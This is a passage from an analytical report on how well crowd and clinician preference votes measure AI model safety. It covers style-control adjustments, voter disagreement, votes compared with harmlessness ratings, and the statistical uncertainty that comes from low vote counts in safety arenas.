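On Compar:IA, adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large 2512 from 3rd place to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, and gpt-oss-120b, which uses heavy formatting, fell by 48. The site's live ranking has a similar adjustment that readers can switch off. On 27 July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked 1st with it and 47th without it.

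Bold text was associated with 15.8% better odds of winning the vote when the visitor had sent only one message, but 3.1% better odds in longer conversations. Visitors chose whether to continue, so conversation length may not have caused the difference. But safety battles on TSArena have a single prompt, the setting where bold text seemed to matter most.

Length also mattered far more among short answers. One standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% better odds when answers were shorter than the median, and 6.3% when they were longer. Refusals are often short, so a second or third sentence might help a refusal much more than it would help a long essay.

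### Style control

Arena introduced this kind of adjustment, known as style control, in 2024, and says it uses the Bradley-Terry model partly because the adjustment is easy to add. The method compares battles between the same models in which the answers differed more or less in style. If a model tends to do better than usual when its answer is longer than usual, the method attributes part of its success to length and lowers its strength score to match.

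For example, suppose a model wins 60% of its votes against a rival, a lead of about 70 Elo points, and its answers are on average two standard deviations longer. If length has the coefficient that Zilinskas and colleagues found, each standard deviation multiplies the model's odds of winning by 1.083, so two multiply them by about 1.17. Removing that effect lowers the odds from 1.5 to about 1.28, which is a 56% chance of winning and a lead of 43 points.

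Style control removes the 27 points whether the extra words are padding or a warning to the parent that two cleaners produce a toxic gas. That is right for padding, but a model that gave the warning earned the points by being more useful. The formula includes only a word count, so it can't distinguish the two cases. This is a serious limitation on a safety site, because the details that make one refusal better than another, such as a warning or a safer alternative, nearly always make the response longer.

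Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether adjusting for formatting brought the ranking closer to the models' real ability by comparing both rankings with seven benchmarks that do not use votes. The raw ranking agreed slightly better with all seven, though none of the differences was large enough to rule out chance. On the broadest benchmark, which covered 38 of the models, the correlation was 0.717 before the adjustment and 0.703 after it. So the adjustment clearly changes the ranking, but there is no sign that it makes the ranking more accurate.

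Refusals may also explain part of the apparent preference for longer answers. Zilinskas and colleagues list refusals among the differences between answers that they could not account for. If voters on Compar:IA dislike refusals, and refusals are short and unformatted, then long, formatted answers win some votes because they aren't refusals.

Style control also corrects only for features that someone has measured, and the French study did not measure tone. Hosking and colleagues found in 2023 that assertive wording affects how people judge errors, and TSArena's makers now acknowledge a similar problem with confident-sounding refusals. If a refusal sounds confident without being longer or using more bold text, style control would not remove its advantage.

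An experiment could settle whether formatting itself changes votes, which the adjustment cannot do. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend showing different voters the same content with different formatting, so that any difference in the votes must come from the formatting. A safety site could test warnings in a similar way, by comparing an answer that contains a warning with one that has the same number of filler words instead. Until an arena has such results, Zilinskas and colleagues advise publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

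### Disagreement among voters

All these figures are averages over the people who happened to vote. Arena is open to anyone, and its visitors are not a cross-section of the public. Jung and colleagues found that about 30% of the prompts in their data concerned programming and AI, which suggests that many visitors are software developers. TSArena's makers do not report choosing representative voters either. Even careful and honest voters may disagree about what safe handling is.

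On contested questions, an average can hide why people voted as they did. Jung and colleagues looked at 81 battles over political or historical disputes in which one answer took a side, the other stayed neutral, and voters picked a winner. The side-taking answers won 54% of the time, a lead that could easily be chance. Most voters may not have cared about neutrality, or they may have cared a great deal about which side an answer took and rewarded answers that agreed with them. TSArena's ratings in its balanced judgment category would be open to the same doubt.

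Haghtalab and colleagues show that the problem lies in the method, so more votes would not fix it. They imagine six models, a to f, and two populations of voters. In the first, 60% of voters rank the models from a down to f, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. In the second, voters have ten different rankings, but everyone's favorite is a, b or c. The vote between any two models splits the same way in both populations, so a Bradley-Terry rating gives the same ranking for both, with a first and f last.

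Readers in the second population who try the top three models will find their favorite, but 40% of readers in the first population will find only the three models they like least. If every pair of models met equally often, the fitted ratings would put model a about 118 Elo points ahead of model f in both populations, and no one could tell from that lead that 40% of the first population likes f best.

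Their proposed remedy is a ranking that meets a condition called local stability. The top k models are locally stable unless more than 1/k of voters prefer the same outside model to all of them. In the first population, the top three models, a, b and c, fail because 40% of voters prefer f to all three, which is over the limit of a third. The method builds a stable list by adding models in rounds, and each round concentrates on the voters whom the earlier choices served badly.

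This method requires knowing something about individual voters. Each voter has to make several comparisons, roughly in proportion to k, the number of models on the list. The site has to choose the pairs based on earlier answers, so it cannot apply the method to votes it has already collected. The mathematical guarantee is also loose. For a single list, it limits the share of dissatisfied voters to somewhat more than 16/k, which is over 100% for a top ten and so does not limit the share at all.

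The method did much better in simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues created artificial voters whose tastes clustered around the rankings in LMArena's 20 largest prompt categories. When voters in each cluster largely agreed, the Bradley-Terry ranking of 20 models failed the condition for the top four and the top five, while the new rankings met it for top lists of every length. Real voters are less consistent than simulated ones, and the researchers say the method still has to be extended to people whose preferences change with the prompt.

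Giving a minority its preferred model makes sense when people differ over tone or how much a refusal should explain. But if 40% of voters liked model f because it helps with scams, the same rule would move a dangerous model up the list. Here too, a separate test for dangerous help would have to come first.

### Do these effects carry over to TSArena?

None of these studies used votes from TSArena, but their findings on formatting and length probably apply there, since TSArena's visitors also read two answers side by side and aren't asked to ignore presentation. The effects could be larger on TSArena, because many battles will be between two refusals that differ little except in presentation, or smaller, because voters are concentrating on risk.

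The inference is much weaker for refusals. Arena's penalty came from people whose own requests had been refused, and a visitor judging a response to a stranger's request might instead favor refusals. TSArena could test this by adding harmless prompts and checking whether refusals still win on them. In the meantime, *Preferred, Not Safer* offers a partial test. Its clinicians rated the safety of the answers as well as voting on them, so their votes can be compared with those ratings and with other features of the answers, such as length.

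## When people also rate safety, do their votes agree with their ratings?

Clinicians compared pairs of medical answers and also rated how harmless each answer was. When the ratings differed, the clinicians nearly always voted for the answer they rated more harmless. But in about two-fifths of the comparisons the ratings were equal, so they cannot explain those votes.

Both findings come from *Preferred, Not Safer*, a preprint that researchers at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, released in August 2026. The researchers reach a harsher conclusion, that clinicians' votes are a poor guide to safety, but their data support only part of it.

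The study's data come from MOOVE, a website where clinicians read a medical case and two anonymous answers to it, choose the better answer and score both on several criteria. The dataset has 26,804 votes on 13 models by more than 730 clinicians, and about 376,000 ratings. An earlier version of the study, *I Can’t Believe It’s Not Safer* by Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, used 18,685 votes from the same platform, so it is not independent confirmation.

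Scores run from −2 to +2. A strong answer gets +2, a mixed one gets 0, one that could mislead or leaves out something important gets −1, and one that is dangerous or seriously misleading gets −2. The researchers count scores of −1 and −2 as failures. They concentrate on two criteria, harmlessness (avoiding dangerous recommendations) and accuracy (getting the facts right and following current guidelines).

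### The most preferred models

The published table lists 12 of the 13 models. The preference score is each model's strength in the Bradley-Terry formula, and the failure rates are shares of ratings.

| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
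| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

GPT-OSS 120B came first in the votes and had the highest rate of harmlessness failures, 18.0%. The researchers contrast it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a "more conservative" model that came second in the votes and failed only 7.2% of the time. By the formula, GPT-OSS would beat Gemini only about 52% of the time, and the margins of error on their preference scores overlap. The second- and third-ranked models in the votes were both among the safest on the list.

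Llama 3.3 70B supports the researchers' case better. It failed on harmlessness 6.8% of the time, yet GPT-OSS would beat it in about 79% of votes.

The researchers also report a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, or −0.64 using ranks instead of values. Neither number matches the table, whose 12 printed rows give about −0.06 by either method when recalculated for this report. The missing thirteenth model cannot explain the gap between the rank correlations, because even the most extreme results for that model would put the recalculated figure only between about −0.26 and 0.17.

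The negative sign is also puzzling. If the −0.61 relates failures to preference scores, the more preferred models failed less often, which is the opposite of what the researchers argue. If it relates failures to ranking positions, where 1 is best, the more preferred models failed more often.

A correlation near zero would still support the weaker claim that a model's place in the preference ranking is of little use for predicting its failure rate. But with only 12 models, a true correlation anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5 could plausibly produce this result.

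### Different models, different cases

A bigger problem is that the models did not all answer the same cases. Each medical specialty chose models that suited its work, and models that could read images got more of the difficult image-based cases.

Failures clustered in a few specialties. Clinicians gave a failing score for harmlessness or accuracy to 89.9% of answers about electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Most of those answers misread the recording. The failure rate was 38.2% in pathology, 3.6% in reproductive health and 0.5% in endocrinology. General surgery had no failures in 41 answers, so by the rule of three its true failure rate could be as high as 7%.

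To see how the mix of cases can distort a comparison, take two equally safe models. Both give harmful answers to 31.2% of pathology cases and 1.4% of reproductive health cases, the average rates in the study. If one model gets half its cases from each specialty, its failure rate is

0.5 × 31.2% + 0.5 × 1.4% = 16.3%

If the other gets only a tenth of its cases from pathology, its failure rate is

0.1 × 31.2% + 0.9 × 1.4% = 4.4%

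The difference of about 12 percentage points is larger than the gap between GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.5 Flash, although neither model is safer. This problem affects votes less, because both answers in a battle deal with the same case. Preference scores and failure rates could therefore disagree even if every clinician always voted for the safer answer.

The researchers acknowledge the imbalance and warn against using the table to compare models directly. Excluding the five models tested on image-based cases removes one source of the imbalance. Among the other seven, the correlation between preference and harmlessness failures is about 0.22 (also calculated for this report), but seven models are too few to distinguish that from zero.

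Some of the published figures also conflict. Harmlessness failures made up 22.0% of ratings on short cases and 36.9% on long ones, yet no model in the table failed more than 18.0% of the time overall. Both sets of figures could be right only if the thirteenth model did far worse than the others and accounted for a large share of the ratings. The comparison between models is therefore the weakest part of the study.

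### When the ratings differ

The researchers also examined individual votes, which avoids comparing models on different cases. They had a vote and a full set of ratings from the same clinician for 5,168 comparisons. They report how often the clinician rated the chosen answer lower than the rejected one, and how often the rating was lower or equal. The other columns here follow from those two figures.

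| Criterion | Chosen answer higher | Equal | Chosen answer lower | Votes for the higher-rated answer, where ratings differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% | 97% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% | 96% |

In 58.0% of votes, the clinician rated one answer more harmless than the other, and about 93% of those votes went to the more harmless answer (54.0% of all votes). The researchers emphasise the remaining 46.0%, in which the clinician rated the chosen answer no more harmless than the other, and describe these votes as carrying no positive safety signal. But most of them (42.0% of all votes) come from equal ratings, where there was no difference in harmlessness for the vote to reflect.

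This pattern resembles the earlier example of model A, in which voters caught nearly every failure but most battles contained none. When the clinicians rated one answer less harmless than the other, they still voted for it 7% of the time. That is close to the 5% assumed for A's dangerous answers, so the assumption seems reasonable for experts.

Two answers rated equal could both have been harmful, since a clinician might have given each of them −2. The researchers do not say how often that happened, which is a serious omission for anyone deciding whether to use a model.

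The 93% probably makes the votes look more reliable than they are, because each vote was compared with ratings from the same person. People who like an answer often give it higher marks for everything, which psychologists call the halo effect. A stricter test would compare one clinician's votes with another clinician's ratings. These would presumably match less often, since clinicians agreed only moderately with one another about harmlessness and even less about accuracy.

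### Does presentation count for more than safety?

The researchers next tested how well different features of the answers predict the votes. They sorted the features into three groups:

- safety, meaning the clinicians' ratings for harmlessness and accuracy;
- presentation, meaning length and the clinicians' ratings for clarity and completeness;
- behavior, meaning whether the model refused or told the user to seek urgent or specialist care.

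For each group they fitted a formula that turns the differences between two answers into a probability that the clinician chooses one of them. They measured its success with McFadden's pseudo-R²:

pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the fitted formula / log-likelihood of a coin toss)

The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a formula assigned to the votes people cast. A formula scores 0 if it does no better than a coin toss and 1 if it predicts every vote with certainty. A score of R means that the geometric mean of those probabilities is 0.5 raised to the power 1 − R.

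| Features in the formula | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | 0.0002 | 50% |
| Safety | 0.551 | 73% |
| Presentation | 0.588 | 75% |
| All three groups | 0.731 | 83% |

Presentation ratings predict the votes slightly better than safety ratings do, but the two groups overlap heavily. Adding presentation to the safety ratings raises the score by about 0.18, while adding safety to the presentation ratings raises it by about 0.14. The remaining 0.41 could come from either group. If an answer was safer, clearer and more complete than its rival, we can't tell from the formula which of these qualities won the vote.

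It is also odd to count completeness as mere presentation, because a medical answer that omits a warning sign may be dangerous. Answers that leave out something important even get −1 on the rating scale. Length would be a fairer measure of presentation. The researchers found that winning answers tended to be longer, but they don't report how well length alone predicts the votes.

They repeated the analysis within specialties. Presentation predicted votes better than safety did in all six groups they list, by the widest margin in urology. The overlap affects these results too, because these analyses used the same features.

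Some evidence suggests that votes are a better guide to accuracy and harmlessness when answers are short. Across models, preference correlated with accuracy at 0.62 for short answers but only 0.01 for long ones. For harmlessness, the correlations were 0.25 for short answers and −0.14 for long ones. The number of models is again very small, but the difference may be because errors are harder to find in a long answer.

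*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a separate project, suggests that formatting alone has little effect on how clinicians rank models. It collected 1,571 votes from clinicians who wrote their own questions. Adjusting for length, formatting and citations produced ratings that correlated at 0.96 with the original ones, though the top model fell to third.

Clinicians gave a reason for 153 of those votes. About a third of the reasons mentioned depth and detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy. Extra detail might make a medical answer safer or merely more impressive. Wu and colleagues did not ask for separate safety ratings, so we can't tell from their data which it did.

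### Reversing votes that contradict the ratings

The EPFL researchers propose using the clinicians' ratings to correct the ranking. If a clinician chose one answer but rated the other higher for harmlessness or accuracy, the researchers reverse the vote. They then refit the Bradley-Terry model, and several models that are more conservative move up the ranking.

This repair assumes that the rating is right whenever it conflicts with a vote, which is questionable because clinicians often disagree about the ratings. A clinician might also sensibly vote for an answer rated one point less harmless because it is much better in other ways, but the rule treats a one-point difference the same as a four-point difference.

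The rule also fails when harmlessness and accuracy conflict. Suppose a clinician rates answer 1 as more harmless and answer 2 as more accurate. If the clinician votes for answer 1, the rule gives the win to answer 2 because it is more accurate. If the clinician votes for answer 2, the rule gives the win to answer 1 because it is more harmless.

The rule reverses at most about 6% of votes among the comparisons with full ratings, because 4.0% contradict the harmlessness rating and 2.1% contradict the accuracy rating. It cannot help when the two answers have equal ratings, even if both are dangerous. It would also leave model A with 63% of its votes, since A won nearly all of them in battles where both answers were safe.

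The researchers do not claim that their adjusted ranking settles which model is safest. They also recommend publishing failure rates alongside preferences, which would be more useful here than the adjusted ranking. If A and B had answered the same prompts and had failure rates of 10% and zero, a reader could tell that B was safer without a corrected vote.

### A separate question about safety

Members of the public can also answer a separate question about safety. Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research, includes one in its HUMAINE project. The project's main report, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), analyses the judgments of 23,404 people in the United States and Britain on 28 models. The researchers recruited set numbers of people by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, then weighted the results to match census data.

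Each participant chose a topic and sent the same three or more messages to two anonymous models. They then compared the models on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation flowed, and "Trust, Ethics & Safety" before picking an overall winner. Participants could declare a tie on any question.

Participants called a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time on the overall winner. So in at least 55% of comparisons, they preferred one model overall but called a tie on safety. A site that asked only the overall question would have counted all those votes as wins and losses.

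Petrova and colleagues use a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that treats a tie as a third result:

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

η measures one model's advantage over the other, and ν measures how readily people call a tie on that question. If two models are evenly matched, η is 0 and the chance of a tie is ν / (2 + ν), so a tie rate of 65% gives a ν of about 3.7, and a rate of 10% gives about 0.22.

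With those values, a model would win half of all comparisons outright on the overall question if it won 1.25 times as often as it lost. To win half outright on the safety question, it would have to win about 16 times as often as it lost, so only a very large difference in perceived safety would produce a clear majority.

*HUMAINE* (2025), Prolific's announcement of the project, gives two possible explanations for the high tie rate. The leading models may have become about equally safe, or the question may not have applied to many of the conversations. The second explanation is very plausible because most participants were looking for information, and sports and cooking were among the most common subjects. A model has few chances to do anything unsafe in a chat about a recipe.

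The answers were also unstable. In the 2025 announcement, Grok-3 had a small lead on trust, ethics and safety, which Prolific advised readers to treat with caution. In the later analysis, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on all five questions. It may have been best at everything, but a halo effect would produce the same result. Other models ranked differently across questions. Magistral Medium, for example, came second for conversational flow and twelfth for trust, ethics and safety.

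Petrova and colleagues recommend asking about safety in scenarios designed to test it. TSArena already has such scenarios, so adding a separate safety question would be a sensible next step. The question might produce fewer ties there than in HUMAINE, except when both models refuse.

Even when people vote on which answer is safer, their votes don't show whether both answers are safe or both are dangerous. MOOVE and Libra's Safety Arena ask people to rate each answer on a fixed scale, which can show this. To limit the halo effect, a site could have some visitors vote on pairs and others rate single answers without seeing the competing answer.

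Expert ratings are expensive, and AI judges are not yet an adequate substitute. In *Fully Open Meditron*, from the same EPFL laboratory, Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026) had an AI model compare medical answers and rate them on nine criteria. It was worse than clinicians at telling answers apart on harmlessness and fairness, and the researchers advise against using its ratings to decide whether a model is ready for use. In one published example, the AI judge called both answers harmless and slightly favored the one that had a table and more detail about the hospital.

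### From medical cases to jailbreaks

At CHUV, the university hospital in Lausanne, 241 clinicians wrote more than 3,700 realistic cases from ordinary medical work for a MOOVE project. The danger in these cases is that the model gives a wrong answer to someone who wants a correct one, whereas the danger in a jailbreak is that it correctly provides the forbidden help the person wants.

Because of this difference, completeness can make one answer safer and another more dangerous. A complete answer about a patient's symptoms is usually safer than one with gaps, so a voter who likes thorough answers will often favor the safer one by accident. On a jailbreak prompt that asks how to make a poison, the same preference could favor the more dangerous answer, because complete instructions are more dangerous than vague ones.

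The 93% figure also comes from experts judging answers in their own field. It would be too high for members of the public voting on medical misinformation, because people without training may be unable to spot an error. But a layperson can probably tell as well as an expert whether a model complied with a request to write a scam message.

The study is least useful for judging how voters treat refusals. Behavior predicted almost none of the votes, but models refused only a few percent of the time, so refusals would have explained very few votes even if every clinician had voted against every refusal. Refusals are likely to be common on TSArena, so a similar analysis there could give a very different result.

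People often vote for one answer while judging both equally safe, and this is probably the finding that carries over best to safety sites. The clinicians did this with medical questions, and HUMAINE's participants did it with everyday ones. It should happen at least as often when two models refuse the same jailbreak. A safety site could check by asking experts to rate a random sample of its answers on MOOVE's scale, then comparing those ratings with its existing votes.

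## How do low vote counts distort win rates and rankings?

Suppose a safety site has collected 500 votes on ten models across 12 categories, an average of about 42 votes per category. Ten models form 45 pairs, so each category averages less than one vote per pair. Each vote compares two models, so each model has about eight votes per category, and reversing one of them would change its win rate by 12 or 13 percentage points.

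These are not TSArena's actual vote counts, which its makers do not report, so its real position could be better or worse.

### How uncertain are a few votes?

If a model wins seven votes out of ten, its win rate is 70%. But a model that wins exactly half its votes in the long run would do at least that well in 17% of samples of ten. A confidence interval shows the range of long-run win rates that fit the recorded votes reasonably well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval, which runs between the two values of

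(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed win rate, n is the number of votes, and z is 1.96 for the usual 95% interval. For seven wins in ten votes, the interval runs from about 40% to 89%, so the model could lose most of its battles or win nearly nine in ten.

A simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), works well for large samples but is unreliable when the win rate is near 0% or 100%. If a model wins all ten votes, p(1 − p) is zero, so the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%.

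Ratings are just as uncertain. Kovuru and Jannu give the standard error, or typical size of the error, for two models that face only each other. In the units of the Bradley-Terry formula, it is

standard error = 1 / √(n × p(1 − p)) ≥ 2 / √n

The standard error of the log-odds of winning is smallest when the models are evenly matched, where it equals 2/√n for n votes. With eight votes it is 0.71, or about 120 Elo points when multiplied by 173.7. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, or 241 points here, which is the difference between an even match and an 80% chance of winning.

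Ratings are less certain on the imaginary site, because each model's eight votes are spread over nine opponents whose ratings are also uncertain. If the models are about equally good and the votes are spread evenly, the rating gap between any two has a standard error of about 160 points. One model would have to lead another by about 315 points, a predicted win rate of 86%, before chance became an implausible explanation.

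A site can also work out in advance how many votes it needs. Suppose a model's true win rate against a rival is p, and the site wants an 80% chance of detecting that this differs from 50%. Statisticians call this chance the power of a test. If the test may raise a false alarm 5% of the time, the number of votes needed is about

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

For a true win rate of 55%, the top of the fraction is about 1.40 and the bottom is 0.05. Dividing and squaring gives about 780 votes. Other win rates need very different numbers:

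| True win rate | Lead in Elo points | Votes needed on that pair |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 |
| 60% | 70 | 190 |
| 70% | 147 | 47 |

Even if the imaginary site used all 42 of a category's votes to compare one pair of models, it could reliably detect a difference only if one model won at least about 71% of the time.

Comparing two results takes more votes than measuring one, because both are uncertain. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a study in which people compared AI-written stories, calculates that its 140 votes on one pairing of models could detect a preference 13 percentage points away from an even split. Two pairings with 140 votes each would have to differ by 18 points to show that their results were different. The same problem arises when a safety site claims that a model handles fraud better than privacy.

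### Why do models with few votes come top?

Imagine 20 equally good models with ten votes each. The chance that a particular model wins eight or more is 56/1,024, or about 5.5%. If the models' results were independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 did so would be

1 − (1 − 0.0547)²⁰ = 0.68

So about two times in three, at least one model would show a win rate of 80% or more despite being no better than the others. This calculation treats the models' results as independent, which is not quite true because one model's win is another's loss, but the approximation is good enough to show the problem. With 100 votes per model, the chance of any model reaching 80% this way would be about one in 90 million.

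The more categories a site has, the more lopsided win rates it is likely to show by chance. Ten models in 12 categories produce 120 category win rates. If every model were equally good in every category and had eight votes in each, a model would win at least seven of its eight votes in about four of the 120 cases and lose at least seven in about four more. A visitor could easily conclude from these results that one model is especially good at child safety and another is especially bad at resisting jailbreaks.

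Low vote counts distort rankings most when some models have far more votes than others. For evenly matched models, chance typically moves a win rate by about 16 percentage points in a sample of ten votes, but by only 1.6 points in a sample of 1,000. The models with the fewest votes will therefore tend to fill both the top and the bottom of a table of win rates. A new model that starts at the top will probably fall as its votes accumulate, and readers may think it has become less safe when only the estimate has changed.

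### What if models face different opponents?

Small samples also produce unequal schedules. Suppose half the opponents on a site are strong and beat an average model 80% of the time, while the other half are weak and lose to it 80% of the time. Models G and H are both average, and each has eight votes. G happens to meet two strong opponents and six weak ones, while H meets six strong and two weak. Their expected win rates are

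G: (2 × 0.20 + 6 × 0.80) / 8 = 65%

H: (6 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.80) / 8 = 35%

Two equal models end up with expected win rates 30 points apart because they faced different opponents, even without any luck in the voting. If the site picks each opponent at random, about 29% of models with eight votes will have a schedule at least this lopsided. With 100 votes, a three-to-one split of opponents would almost never happen by chance, although a site could still create one by choosing pairs unevenly.

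*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests comparing every model with the same opponent. Another solution is to fit Bradley-Terry ratings, adjusting the models' estimated strengths until each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If G wins five votes and H wins three, both get roughly average ratings, because an average model would win 5.2 votes against G's opponents and 2.8 against H's. The accuracy of this correction depends on the estimates of the opponents' strengths, which may also rest on a handful of votes.

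Ratings can rank all the models only if the votes link them all. If six models have been compared only with one another, and the other four only with one another, the votes don't show which group is stronger. The site could add 500 points to the rating of every model in one group, and the ratings would fit the votes equally well. Random pairing makes such a split very unlikely even with 42 votes, but it could happen if a site added new models in batches and compared each one only with others from its batch.

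### When does the rating calculation fail?

A link between models is not always enough. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, gives the example of a player who beats another five times in a row. If the player wins each game with probability p, the probability of five wins is p⁵, which keeps rising as p approaches 1:

| Winning probability p | Lead in Elo points | Probability of five wins in five |
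|---|---|---|
| 90% | 382 | 59.0% |
| 99% | 798 | 95.1% |
| 99.9% | 1,200 | 99.5% |

A larger lead always fits the votes slightly better, so the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the data most probable, is an infinite lead. Software will often report a finite number anyway, but that number depends on the software's settings. The code behind *RankJudge* (2026), a test of AI judges, does not let any model's strength fall below one ten-billionth, which is 4,000 Elo points below a strength of 1.

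In 1957, the mathematician Lester Ford worked out exactly when the fit has a single finite answer. His condition, as stated in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), is that however the models are divided into two groups, at least one model in each group must have beaten a model in the other. A model that has never lost breaks this condition because it can be placed in a group by itself, which no other model has beaten, and a model that has never won breaks it too.

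If all ten models on the imaginary site were equally good and the site drew pairs at random, about one category in five would contain a model with no losses or no wins, so two or three of the 12 categories would have no finite set of ratings. Such categories would be more common if some models were much better than others.

A whole group of models can also be unbeaten by the rest. Suppose five models resist every jailbreak, the other five comply, and voters always choose the refusal. The votes separate the safe models from the dangerous ones perfectly, but the rating gap between the groups is infinite. With more votes, an occasional careless choice or an unusually bad refusal would probably give the weaker group a win and make the ratings finite. Sites can also prevent infinite ratings by adding a few imaginary votes.

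The bootstrap, a common way of measuring uncertainty, does not reveal the problem. It draws votes at random from the recorded ones, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size, then recalculates the result. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the result varies. If the recorded votes are five wins and no losses, every new set is the same, so the bootstrap gives an uncertainty of zero. The Wilson interval for the win rate from the same votes runs from 57% to 100%, which corresponds to a lead of about 46 Elo points or more.

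Even with four wins and one loss, about a third of the new sets will leave out the loss and produce an infinite gap again.

### When votes are not independent

The margins so far assume that each vote is a separate piece of evidence. But Arena tells visitors they may vote as often as they like, and someone who dislikes long refusals will probably dislike them every time. Fifty votes from that person are weaker evidence of public opinion than one vote each from 50 people, even if the person is honest.

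This problem is likely to be worse on small sites. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. Kovuru and Jannu expect a young arena to get most of its votes from a few people.

Votes on the same battle are also correlated. If one of the two answers is unusually good, most voters will choose it, and the tenth vote adds little to the first nine. *RankJudge* similarly notes that an ambiguous pair of conversations can mislead many AI judges at once.

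Statisticians call a set of related votes a cluster. If every cluster has m votes and the correlation between votes in the same cluster is r, then n votes are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. When r is zero, nothing is lost. When r is 1, everyone in a cluster votes the same way and each cluster counts as a single vote.

Suppose a site compares two models on 50 prompts and collects ten votes on each, for 500 in total. If the split of opinion varies evenly from prompt to prompt, from unanimous support for one answer to unanimous support for the other, r is 1/3. The 500 votes are then worth

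500 / (1 + 9/3) = 125

independent votes, and the true standard error is twice the one the site would calculate by ignoring the clusters. More votes on the same 50 prompts would help only up to a point, since even a million would be worth no more than 150 independent votes. The site would learn very precisely which of those answers people prefer, but little about how the models handle other prompts. New prompts would be a better use of visitors' time.

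Clustering can make the standard error much larger in real data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured this effect on fixed tests that ask related questions. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, accounting for the clusters made the standard error 3.05 times as large, which is equivalent to losing about 90% of the data. The standard error was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which translates the same maths questions into several languages, but only 1.10 times as large on the reading test RACE-H.

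Votes can cluster by person and by prompt at the same time. In the study of AI-written stories, seven people judged the same 20 pairs of stories for each pairing of models. In 12 of the study's 18 sets of results, differences between readers explained more of the variation than differences between stories did. A bootstrap that resampled the stories but ignored differences between readers made the study's results look too conclusive.

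A site can correct for multiple votes from the same person only if it records who cast each vote. Zilinskas and colleagues acknowledge that their resampling of the French arena's battles treats each battle as independent and cannot account for people who voted repeatedly. Kovuru and Jannu would calculate intervals that group votes by person, and would publish none unless there were more voters than ratings to estimate. In their example with five AI agents, 211 votes are enough for usable intervals if each comes from a different person, but not if they all come from three people.

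### Minimum vote counts

The simplest protection is to withhold a rating until it has enough votes behind it. TTS Arena, the site for synthetic voices, lists a model after 100 votes and calls its rating preliminary until it has 300. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy updated in April 2026, requires at least 1,000 for any model, and Kovuru and Jannu's design requires 30 battles. Their formula for two models that meet only each other gives a rough idea of the precision at each threshold:

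| Votes | Where the threshold applies | Smallest 95% margin in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Kovuru and Jannu's design | ±124 |
| 100 | TTS Arena, first listing | ±68 |
| 300 | TTS Arena, no longer preliminary | ±39 |
| 1,000 | Arena | ±22 |

A win rate's margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so halving the margin takes four times as many votes.

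A safety site that ranks models by category would need to apply its minimum vote count to each category separately. On the imaginary site, the average model has 100 votes overall, enough for a listing on TTS Arena, but only eight in each category. Giving all ten models 100 votes in each of the 12 categories would take 6,000 votes, and giving them 1,000 would take 60,000. Until a model reaches the minimum in a category, leaving its rating blank is more informative than showing one that could be wrong by 200 points, because readers can see that the evidence is missing.

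### Intervals and rank ranges

Once a model has enough votes to be listed, the site can show how uncertain the model's position is. TTS Arena shows a margin beside each rating and sorts the models by the bottom of the interval. A model rated 1,600 ± 150 therefore appears below one rated 1,550 ± 30, because 1,450 is lower than 1,520. This stops a new model from reaching the top after a few lucky wins. On a safety site, it could also be unfair to a new model, because readers may take a low position as evidence of danger when the model has only had few votes.

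Many readers look only at the ranks, and *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) argues for giving intervals for those as well as, or instead of, the scores. Arena does this with what it calls a rank spread:

- the best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval;
- the worst possible rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval.

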